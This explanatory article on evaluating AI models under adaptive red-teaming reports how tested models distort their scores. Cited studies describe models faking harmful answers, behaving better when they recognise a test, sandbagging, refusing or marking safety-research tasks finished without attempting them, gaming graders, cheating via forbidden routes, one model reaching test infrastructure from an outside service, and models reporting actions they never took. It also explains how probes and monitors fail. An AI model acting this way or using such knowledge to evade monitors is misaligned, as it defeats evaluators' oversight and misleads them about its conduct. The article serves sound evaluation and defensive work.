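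Using the same tests and the same number of attempts doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. In one calculation by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge flags 76% of the first model's failures and 16% of its acceptable answers, but 90% of the second model's failures and 30% of its acceptable answers. The shop can correct both measured rates with the formula from the section on scorers, but it needs a separate set of human labels for each assistant.

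## How the model under test can distort its own score

The corrections so far deal with errors in the tester's own tools, such as a scorer that misjudges responses or a search that tries rare messages too often. They assume that the target responds to a test as it would to the same message from a customer, and that it hasn't learned to produce whatever the scorer rewards. Some recent models break these assumptions, which can make the result too high or too low.

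| Distortion | Example with the refund assistant | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic dishonesty | It tells a suspected cheat that the money is on its way, but sends nothing | A judge that reads only the replies counts too many failures |
| Better behaviour after recognising a test | It declines a refund that it would have paid to a real customer | The failure rate looks too low |
| Sandbagging | It deliberately fails a test of whether it can alter approval records | The shop underestimates what it can do and leaves the records unprotected |
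| Grader gaming | On a test that counts closed complaints, it closes complaints without solving them | The shop overestimates how well it does its job |

The measurement is wrong whether or not the model means to mislead. Intent is much harder to establish than the effect, and the evidence for it differs a lot among the four.

### Faked harmful answers

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) tested more than 80 models on plainly harmful requests. The prompt told each model to sacrifice either honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by really complying, and gave an example of each. Many models chose to write fake answers.

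Which models will fake is hard to predict. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 had a strong tendency to fake, but Grok 3 didn't. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked. Across 41 models, faking had no reliable relation to general capability. Letting a model reason before answering made no significant difference either.

The experiment shows which of the three options models prefer when presented with all of them, but not how often a model would fake without being offered that option. For that, the paper relies mostly on scattered observations, including reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that seemed to go along with a harmful request but gave a harmless answer.

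To find out whether scorers can detect fakes, the researchers instructed the models to write them and removed any refusals. They gave the remaining responses to eight judges: HarmBench, WildGuard, Llama Guard, JailJudge, HarmScore, ShieldGemma, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The fakes fooled all of them, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. StrongREJECT and HarmScore are supposed to assess whether an answer is useful, but they couldn't distinguish fakes from genuine answers. Llama Guard did best, probably because it tends to miss all kinds of harmful text. Spotting a fake can take expert knowledge. For example, one model described how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

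A wrong answer could also be accidental, so Panfilov and colleagues looked for deliberate errors in school mathematics. They used two versions of the same problems, one about harmless subjects and one about harmful ones. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong when told to deceive, it probably could have solved both.

They then tried to detect these errors with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They had trained the probes on pairs of honest and dishonest statements about the same fact. For comparison, GPT-5 read each model's written reasoning and answer and judged whether it was deceiving the user. The scores below combine precision and sensitivity, and 100 is perfect.

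| Model | Probe | GPT-5 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 96 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80 | 87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 0 |

On the harmful requests, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fakes from the three largest models and less than 5% of those models' answers to ordinary questions. A probe could pass this test by reacting to the harmful subject, which makes it easier than the mathematics test, where the correct and the deliberately wrong answers both deal with harmful subjects. By pushing QwQ-32B's activations along the probe's direction, the researchers could lower the share of deliberate errors to 5% or raise it to 96%, so the probe seems to detect something the model uses when it deceives.

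There is good evidence that these three models faked deliberately, although they were mostly following an instruction to fake. The probes also require access to the model's internals, and they gave no useful signal for models whose written reasoning didn't reflect what they were doing.

In another experiment, the researchers ran an automated attack, which improves its prompt step by step, against a Qwen3-32B that they had told to fake harmful answers. HarmBench's judge scored the outputs as harmful almost from the start, but the probe classified 96% of them as fakes. An adaptive test that relied on this judge would keep those prompts as its best seeds and go on refining them, even though they had never produced a harmful answer.

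The shop's log program avoids this problem, because it doesn't read the chat.

### Behaving better on a test

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined evaluation awareness in four models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage AI safety research. The team built the tests on Petri and copied the tools of Claude Code, a coding assistant, to make the tests more realistic.

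They measured *spoken awareness*, which is a mention of being tested in the model's output or reasoning, and *recognition*, which is the ability to identify a test when asked. To measure recognition, they either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was the test, or asked at the end of a conversation whether it had been one.

| Spoken awareness | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
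| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing doubts, and the models often went on to do the task as if it were real. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

Recognition depended on the task. When the simulated assistant did ordinary coding work, models could hardly tell its transcripts from real sessions by AISI staff. Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% right, where guessing would give 50%. Models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation. According to AISI, the improved setup mostly removed awareness caused by the environment, but awareness caused by the task remains. A good copy of the order system would likewise help the shop, but the assistant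 may still take a message for a test if it contains a named employee, a deadline and a threat.

As far as the researchers could tell, none of the four models sabotaged anything. A language-model judge flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a selection of them found only false alarms. This evidence would be stronger if the models had taken the scenarios for real work. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't get caught.

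Retries can also distort the score in a subtler way. Petri's auditor often rolls a conversation back when the target mentions a test, so the final version of a conversation contains fewer mentions than the average version. The researchers report the two separately. But the auditor can react to the target's awareness only if it appears in the text. With many retries, the auditor could end up keeping conversations in which the target recognised the test but didn't mention it. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor for now, because their auditor does little of this selection.

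### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, contains AISI results that separate the two measures. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote the figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
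| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who counted only mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths. But the 45.5% figure may overstate awareness, because the question itself brings up the possibility of a test, and a model may say yes without having thought of it during the task. The share of tests that Opus 4.6 recognised at the time is unknown.

Later models don't follow a single trend. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports signs of awareness in about 29% of audit conversations, based on the model's internal activations. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is more reliable, but that would follow only if the detector missed few cases of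 awareness.

Donnelly and colleagues tested how much such detectors miss. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to stop mentioning tests in words. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but in only 5% on HarmBench. When they told the model it wasn't being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark they tried.

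They then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 over four benchmarks. A method that translates activations into words reached 0.72, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best version of each method after seeing the results.

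The poor result may be partly due to the sign, however. The sign correlated fairly well with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (rank correlation 0.42), but it was slightly less common where that model had suspected its behaviour was being tested (−0.09). A working detector for that kind of suspicion would therefore still predict the sign badly. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a negative probe result as proof that the target mistook a test for real use.

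Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, but also a study of open reasoning models that found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing the internal signs of awareness in the Mythos Preview tests made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

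These interventions can show that awareness causes better behaviour, but not that the model behaves better *in order to* pass, since it might just be more careful when a situation looks staged.

### Deliberately low scores

A model sandbags when it deliberately lowers its score on a test of ability. Panfilov and colleagues distinguish this from strategic dishonesty, in which the model misleads a malicious user with a fake answer, because sandbagging misleads the evaluator who decides whether to release the model. They cite earlier studies in which models covertly underperformed in simulated settings, for example to avoid retraining. Those studies show that models can sandbag when a setting gives them a reason to, but they don't show that a released model has done so on a real test.

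A low score alone can't show whether a model is unable to do a task, unwilling to do it or pretending to be unable. The mathematics experiment is a good template because it first established that the model could solve the same problem in another form.

The AISI case study shows how a model can score low without pretending to be less capable. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate. In runs without a user, they frequently used a tool to mark the task as finished without attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes reconsidered and did the work. In those cases, a scorer that counted the first response as a failed attempt would have wrongly recorded the model as unable to do the task.

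### High scores without the intended work

Ordinary testing has produced many examples of grader gaming. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and counted runs in which a model got credit for a solution the test wasn't meant to accept. They separated grader gaming from *solution contamination*, in which the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

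| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

A language model searched the logs and people confirmed each successful case, so the shares are lower bounds. The tested models were from 2024 and 2025. CAISI warns that the logs came from tests run for other purposes, with different sets of models on different benchmarks.

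Averages over several models can also mislead. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from five runs, all by o4-mini. That model attempted 498 tasks, so about 1% of its runs succeeded by gaming the grader, while the search found no such runs by the other four models. But on CVE-Bench, several models exploited gaps in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks contributed more to the high rate than any one model did.

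Attempts were much more common than successes. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but none guessed right.

CAISI argues in its *Background* to the study that whether a measurement is valid depends on what the evaluator intended, so a model can invalidate a test without breaking any stated rule. CAISI makes no claim about the model's own intent. It adds that a loophole puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage. If two models are equally good at repairing software, one that also passes some tests by switching off a check will rank higher.

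AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, uses a narrower definition. It counts actions that are out of scope for the task or that the rules forbid. AISI's tests ask a model to find a hidden string in a simulated computer network, and a language model reviewed each run for attempts to get it by a forbidden route. All five models attempted this in some runs. The Decoder lists the rates:

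| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance alone could shift it by about three percentage points either way, and the order of the three GPT models means little. The table also can't be compared with CAISI's, which counts successes. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to their knowledge no cheating has inflated those results.

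AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating within or across companies. CAISI mentions an earlier experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. These findings may not conflict, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed. One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and the model persisted so long that it tried to reach the test infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert.

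When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning often contained nothing about the forbidden action, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Those cases are the closest these tests come to showing intent, though AISI says its label for this behavior doesn't imply any.

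### One model with three time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup.

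| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Each way of handling the runs in which Sol cheated rests on a different assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval.

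METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and from the general trend in AI progress that Sol isn't far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

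METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore ambiguous, as is a low rate of spoken awareness.

### How feedback magnifies the error

An adaptive run also uses the distorted score to decide how many tests each kind of message gets next.

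Suppose the shop tests two kinds of message, and the assistant wrongly refunds 20% of each when real customers send them. In kind A, the customer claims that a named employee approved the refund. In kind B, the customer attaches a supposed letter from the manager. The shop's test letters look staged, so the assistant recognises 75% of the kind B messages as tests and declines all of those refunds. It wrongly refunds 20% of the other 25%, so the shop observes a failure rate of $0.25\times 0.20=0.05$, or 5%. The assistant never recognises a kind A test, so the shop observes the true rate of 20% for that kind.

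If the generator writes the same number of new tests around every failure, each round multiplies a category's share of the budget by its observed failure rate, apart from an adjustment that keeps the total at 100%. The ratio between the two kinds therefore grows by a factor of $0.20/0.05=4$ each time:

| Rounds completed | Share for A | Share for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
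| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 64 to 1 |

In a fourth round of 1,000 tests, kind B gets about 15, and there's about a 45% chance that none of them fails. The shop could easily drop kind B as harmless. Without the distortion, each kind would still get 500 tests.

In general, let $r$ be the true failure rate of a kind of message and $g$ the share of tests that the target recognises and then passes. After $k$ rounds, starting from equal shares $b_A$ and $b_B$, the ratio is

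$$\frac{b_A}{b_B}=\left(\frac{(1-g_A)\,r_A}{(1-g_B)\,r_B}\right)^{k}.$$

If the assistant failed on 80% of real letters instead of 20%, the observed rates would be equal, and the search would treat the two kinds alike although one was four times worse.

Faked failures have the opposite effect on the search. Suppose the assistant never sends money in kind C but claims to have sent it in 40% of tests, and the shop's judge reads only the replies. Kind C's observed failure rate is then twice kind A's. After three rounds, kind C gets eight times as many tests as kind A, and none of them can find a wrongful refund.

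Some budget rules don't compound like this. A program that set the shares from only the latest observed rates would stop at 4 to 1. Thompson sampling would also come to favour A heavily, because more results would leave less doubt that A's observed rate is higher. A minimum number of tests keeps B in the run, but the earlier figure of 14 was based on a fifth of tests failing. At an observed rate of 5%, 14 tests would produce no failures about half the time, and the shop would need 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

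Feedback could sometimes reduce the distortion. The letters that do cause a refund are the ones the assistant didn't recognise as tests. If their wording made them convincing, new letters based on them should be convincing too, and the observed rate for B would rise towards 20%. But that would take a few rounds, and B may have lost most of its budget by then.

### Why importance weights don't repair the estimate

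Suppose A and B are equally common among the messages the shop wants to measure. In the fourth round, each test of A has an importance weight of about $0.5/0.985=0.51$ and each test of B a weight of about $0.5/0.0154=32.5$. The expected estimate is

$$0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0.05=0.125.$$

The weights exactly correct the 64-to-1 imbalance, but the estimate is 12.5% instead of 20%. The remaining error comes from B's tests, which recorded a 5% failure rate where real customers would cause failures 20% of the time. More tests would only narrow the margin of error around 12.5%.

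Correcting for the scorer's mistakes doesn't help either when the assistant declines the refund because it recognises a test. The log program correctly reports that no money went out, and a person reading the transcript would agree. Human labels can help with faked answers if the labellers know enough to recognise a fake.

If the shop knew that the assistant recognised and passed 75% of the tests in kind B, it could divide the observed 5% failure rate by the remaining 25% and recover the true rate of 20%. But the shop can only count how often the assistant *mentions* a test. If that happened in 10% of the conversations, the same correction would give $0.05/0.90$, or about 5.6%.

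## Checks that protect the search from a distorted score

A tester can't correct for awareness they can't measure, but they can set up the run so that a distorted score does less damage and is easier to notice. They would normally apply the checks below in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

### Confirming failures with a second scorer

After each round, a second scorer that played no part in choosing the seeds should check the failures that the first one reported. The search collects cases that the first scorer wrongly marked as failures along with the real ones, and rechecking them with the same scorer would repeat its mistakes.

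In the earlier example of 10,000 tests, the scorer flagged 90 real failures and 495 safe responses. Suppose the second scorer has the same error rates, catching 90% of failures and wrongly flagging 5% of safe responses. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first scorer's, 81 failures and about 25 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 15% to 77%. If it also flags half of the safe responses that the first scorer wrongly flagged, about 248 false alarms remain and precision is only 25%. Two language models that score the same replies can easily share that many mistakes, so a different kind of scorer helps more than a second language model.

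The best second scorer checks what happened rather than what the assistant wrote. If a judge that reads only the replies guides the search, the log program can be the second scorer, and it will reject every test in which the assistant claimed to have sent money but didn't. If the log program guides the search, the shop can add up everything of value that left the test system, including gift cards and store credit, and compare it with the approvals on record. Harmful text often has no outcome to check, so the tester needs an expert to confirm the result, or a probe for strategic dishonesty if the tester has access to the model's internals.

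Outcome checks can be fooled too. One CVE-Bench task required models to exploit a particular flaw that would make a server hang, but the scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead overwhelmed the server with random data, and the program counted the task as solved. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding checks hidden from the tested model, such as extra software tests with different values from the ones it can see.

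This check covers only the flagged cases, so it takes little work but can't find failures that the first scorer missed or that the assistant avoided because it recognised the test.

The shop should build new tests only on confirmed failures, so that false ones don't guide the search. But the second scorer then also steers the search, which can start to collect cases that this scorer wrongly confirms. The final count therefore needs another independent check, such as a person reading 50 confirmed cases chosen at random.

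### Reserving tests that ignore the score

The shop can also set aside part of every round for tests chosen without using any score. In the feedback example, three rounds of distorted results left the supposed letters from the manager with about 15 of 1,000 tests. If the shop reserves 10% of the tests and splits them evenly between the two kinds of message, the letters get 50, and their 1.5% share of the other 900 adds about 14. At the observed failure rate of 5%, the chance that no letter causes a wrongful refund falls from about 45% to 4%, and the named-employee messages lose only about 5% of their tests.

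An exploration minimum also guarantees a number of tests, but the program can fill it with variants of the highest-scoring letters. The shop should draw the letters for the reserve at random, preferably from those customers have sent.

The reserve keeps letters in the run, but it doesn't reveal the failures the assistant hides when it recognises a letter as a test. The observed failure rate for letters stays at about 5%, and it would be zero if the assistant recognised every letter as a test. The reserve also provides few tests of each kind of message when there are many kinds. If 100 tests are split among 20 kinds, each kind gets five, and five tests have about a one-in-three chance of missing a weakness that causes failures 20% of the time.

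People should label the whole reserve, including the tests that the scorer passed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups, recommends reading a sample of unflagged cases to find out what an automated reviewer misses. Ideally, the people labelling shouldn't know the reviewer's verdict or what result the researchers expect. For the shop, this means people read 100 more transcripts per round. If they find no failures that the scorer missed, the shop can be 95% confident that the scorer misses failures in fewer than about 3% of such tests. A sample this size is enough to expose a badly broken scorer, but not one that misses a rare kind of failure.

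### Measuring how real a test looks

To reduce the hiding itself, the shop has to make its tests harder to distinguish from real use and measure whether it has succeeded. Counting how often the assistant mentions being tested misses cases where it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Asking a model to rate a single transcript for realism is also unreliable. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

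These Anthropic researchers therefore use a comparison, the *realism win rate*. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a real one and has to say which is the test. The researchers repeat this with $N$ real transcripts $d_1,\dots,d_N$, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gets it wrong:

$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge takes } d_j \text{ for the test}].$$

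If the judge couldn't tell them apart at all, $W$ would be about 50%.

The researchers ran 50 Petri audits in which Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug but faced an impossible software test that it wasn't allowed to change. With Petri's usual invented material, the average win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, it rose to 32.8%.

The share of audits in which Sonnet 4.5 cheated didn't change significantly, a result Kissane and colleagues call preliminary. Recognising a coding test may have little effect on how this model behaves. The tests may also still have been too unconvincing, since a model might behave differently only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. In the later experiment by Slater and colleagues, a codebase sharply lowered the reward-hacking scores, so realism may matter more for some targets and auditors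 than for others.

Adding the real material helped much less when the task itself looked suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%.

The win rate also depends heavily on the real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each comparison set, and one set consisted entirely of the first author's own coding sessions. With such a set, a judge can spot the tests by always picking the more dramatic transcript. Real conversations containing harmful requests also tended to lose when paired with ordinary real ones. The shop should therefore compare its test letters with letters that real customers have attached, including fraudulent ones, because even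 a real customer's forged letter would look like a test next to everyday questions about parcels.

### Spending more compute on realism

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a study from September, tried two ways to raise the win rate. The first, *critique refinement*, spends extra computation on everything the auditor does:

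1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and revises each twice. The revised drafts are then compared in a knockout, and the winner goes into the conversation.

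The second technique, DISH, applies to coding agents. It runs the target inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, instead of having the auditor imitate one. The target receives that tool's actual instructions and tool definitions, while the auditor still simulates the rest.

The realism win rates below come from 149 test instructions for critique refinement and 24 coding instructions for DISH.

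| Target | Petri alone → critique refinement | Petri alone → DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. On the coding instructions, combining the two techniques gave the highest win rate for every target, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was only 9%. In another experiment, the researchers started each audit with the first message of a real coding session and compared the audit with the original session. The best single technique had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so these models could usually pick out the simulation even when the task was real.

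More realistic tests revealed different failures. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm the auditor had placed inside routine work. Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and reported actions it hadn't taken. The refund rule is meant to prevent such failures. GPT-5.5 scored lower for bad behaviour, partly because it no longer took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in the realistic audits.

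Critique refinement uses a lot of compute. To match it, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave an ordinary auditor up to 235 turns instead of 30 and let it roll back and try again. That auditor's worst conversations contained more bad behaviour than the refined audits, but its most realistic ones reached a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same instructions. A team that just wants to find any failure should probably use the compute for more attempts. If the team suspects that the assistant behaves well because it recognises tests, the compute is better used to make the audits more realistic.

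Making a test more realistic can also move it away from its purpose. The shop's customer might become very believable but never ask for an unauthorized refund. For GPT-5.5, the score for staying on the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the aim of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

The target also helps write its own test, so it could in principle steer the auditor towards easy scenarios or leave signals for itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it. Because copies of the target both chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts, part of the gain may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic. That matters less if the test only needs to seem realistic to this target, but it makes the win rate a weaker measure of how closely the test resembles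 real use.

The shop has an easier option because it has a log of real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention two projects that replay real conversations instead of inventing them, one of which adds the test at the end. The shop could remove personal details from a logged conversation, replay it in the copy of its system and change only the last message. The assistant may still find that message suspicious, but everything before it would be real. The assistant could still exploit a gap in the scoring, even if the test were perfectly realistic.

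### Reviewing the transcripts

Grader gaming often leaves traces in the record of what the model did. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Each of three language models receives the same material:

- the full transcript, with tool calls and their results;
- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category;
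- the original score and information about the intended solution.

Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, giving a reason, the relevant message numbers, a confidence from 1 to 10 and whether the cheating led directly to success. The tool averages the reviewers' confidence, and the published results include only cases with an average of at least 5. A case rated 10, 2 and 2 would be left out even though one reviewer is certain, so people should read the cases on which the reviewers disagree most.

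CAISI used such disagreements to find unclear rules in its instructions. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search. People read the flagged cases, and the team used their findings to narrow the definitions. CAISI kept the human labels to test later versions of the tool. Reviewers became much more reliable at spotting unintended solutions once they could see the intended one. Rewriting the rules given to the tested models also reduced false alarms. The shop, for example, would have to decide in advance whether a note in the order record counts as an approval.

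People still have to confirm what the tool flags and add new examples to its instructions when models find new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues point out that the whole setup has to be validated again if the reviewer model is replaced. They also warn that a reviewer model sometimes starts doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or reports something that isn't there. Asking it to cite the relevant lines makes false reports easier to catch. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) produces a report of the agent's activities with links to the original turns, so a person can check a label without reading the whole transcript.

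The review has to cover actions as well as written reasoning. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because the model decides when to reason in writing. AISI also ran its automated monitor on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much the monitor missed, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Transcript review can catch grader gaming, broken tests and cases where the auditor mistakenly wrote an approval into the order record. It is much weaker against sandbagging, because a deliberate error can look like a genuine mistake, and it can't detect a model's awareness of being tested if the text shows no sign of it.

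### Planting known weaknesses

The last check tests the search itself. The shop makes copies of the assistant, plants weaknesses in them and counts how many the search finds. A planted weakness could be a hidden instruction to accept any approval from a particular department, or extra training that has the same effect. The people running the search shouldn't know what to look for.

Suppose the search finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, and 30 natural ones in the original assistant. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the search found 60% of the natural ones too, and their total is

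$$\frac{30}{12/20}=50,$$

which leaves 20 undiscovered. Even then, the estimate is rough. With only 20 planted weaknesses, the 95% interval for the search's success rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which corresponds to a total of anywhere from 37 to 83.

The assumption that planted and natural weaknesses are equally hard to find causes more trouble. Testers plant weaknesses they can think of, and a generator is likely to test for the same ones. A planted instruction may also cause a failure nearly every time, while a natural weakness might do so once in five attempts. If the assistant hides its natural weaknesses when it recognises a test but still fails on the planted ones, the planted ones will make the search look far better than it is. If the search found only 30% of the natural weaknesses, there are 100 of them, not 50.

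*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of planting a hidden behaviour matters. The researchers made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from documents that described it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. An automated investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

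Averaged over the investigator's tools, 51.3% of runs succeeded in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups contained the same 14 behaviours. If the shop used one of these figures as its success rate, it would estimate from the 30 natural weaknesses it had found that there were about 58 or about 135 in total, depending only on how someone had planted the other weaknesses.

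The choice of tool also changed which behaviours the investigator found. With ordinary chat, it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read Petri transcripts, the counts were 37 and 41. A tool's success rate on one kind of weakness therefore doesn't show how well it finds another. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find in general, because narrow training changes a model in a small and recognisable way.

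A tester must also check that each planted weakness works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. If six of the shop's 20 planted weaknesses didn't work, the search found 12 of the 14 that did, and the estimated total falls from 50 to 35.

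This check takes more work than the others, because the shop has to build the copies and run the search on them. The shop also shouldn't put all 20 weaknesses into one copy, because a search that favours failures would use up its budget on the easiest few and neglect the rest.

### A planted sign of evaluation awareness

Planting can also test detectors of evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write a section sign when it believed it was being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do this, then on edited answers that kept the sign but left out any reasoning about tests. The sign gave them a known answer for each conversation to check a detector against.

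A tester could easily have missed that the detectors were unreliable. A linear probe scored 0.93 out of 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but between 0.44 and 0.49 on the three other sets, which is no better than chance. Every puzzle prompt began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. The probe had probably relied on the wording, and a tester who tried it only on the puzzles would have concluded that it worked.

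The planted behaviour was much rarer on tasks with tools. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 5% when they didn't. On two sets of tasks with tools, telling the model raised the rate only to 6.3% and 0.4%. The refund assistant also uses tools, so this model would be a poor test of a detector for it. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy in several respects, because the model relies on obvious clues. If a detector fails here, there is little reason to trust it on subtler cases, but one that passes would still need testing on them.

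### What a test report should disclose

Readers need the details of a run to judge whether these checks worked. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned this only by reading transcripts that other testers had published. It recommends publishing transcripts, at least for a representative subset of tasks, or describing the setup and the review method where that isn't possible. For an adaptive run, the report should give:

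- the question, the budget, the stopping rule and the number of attempts per message;
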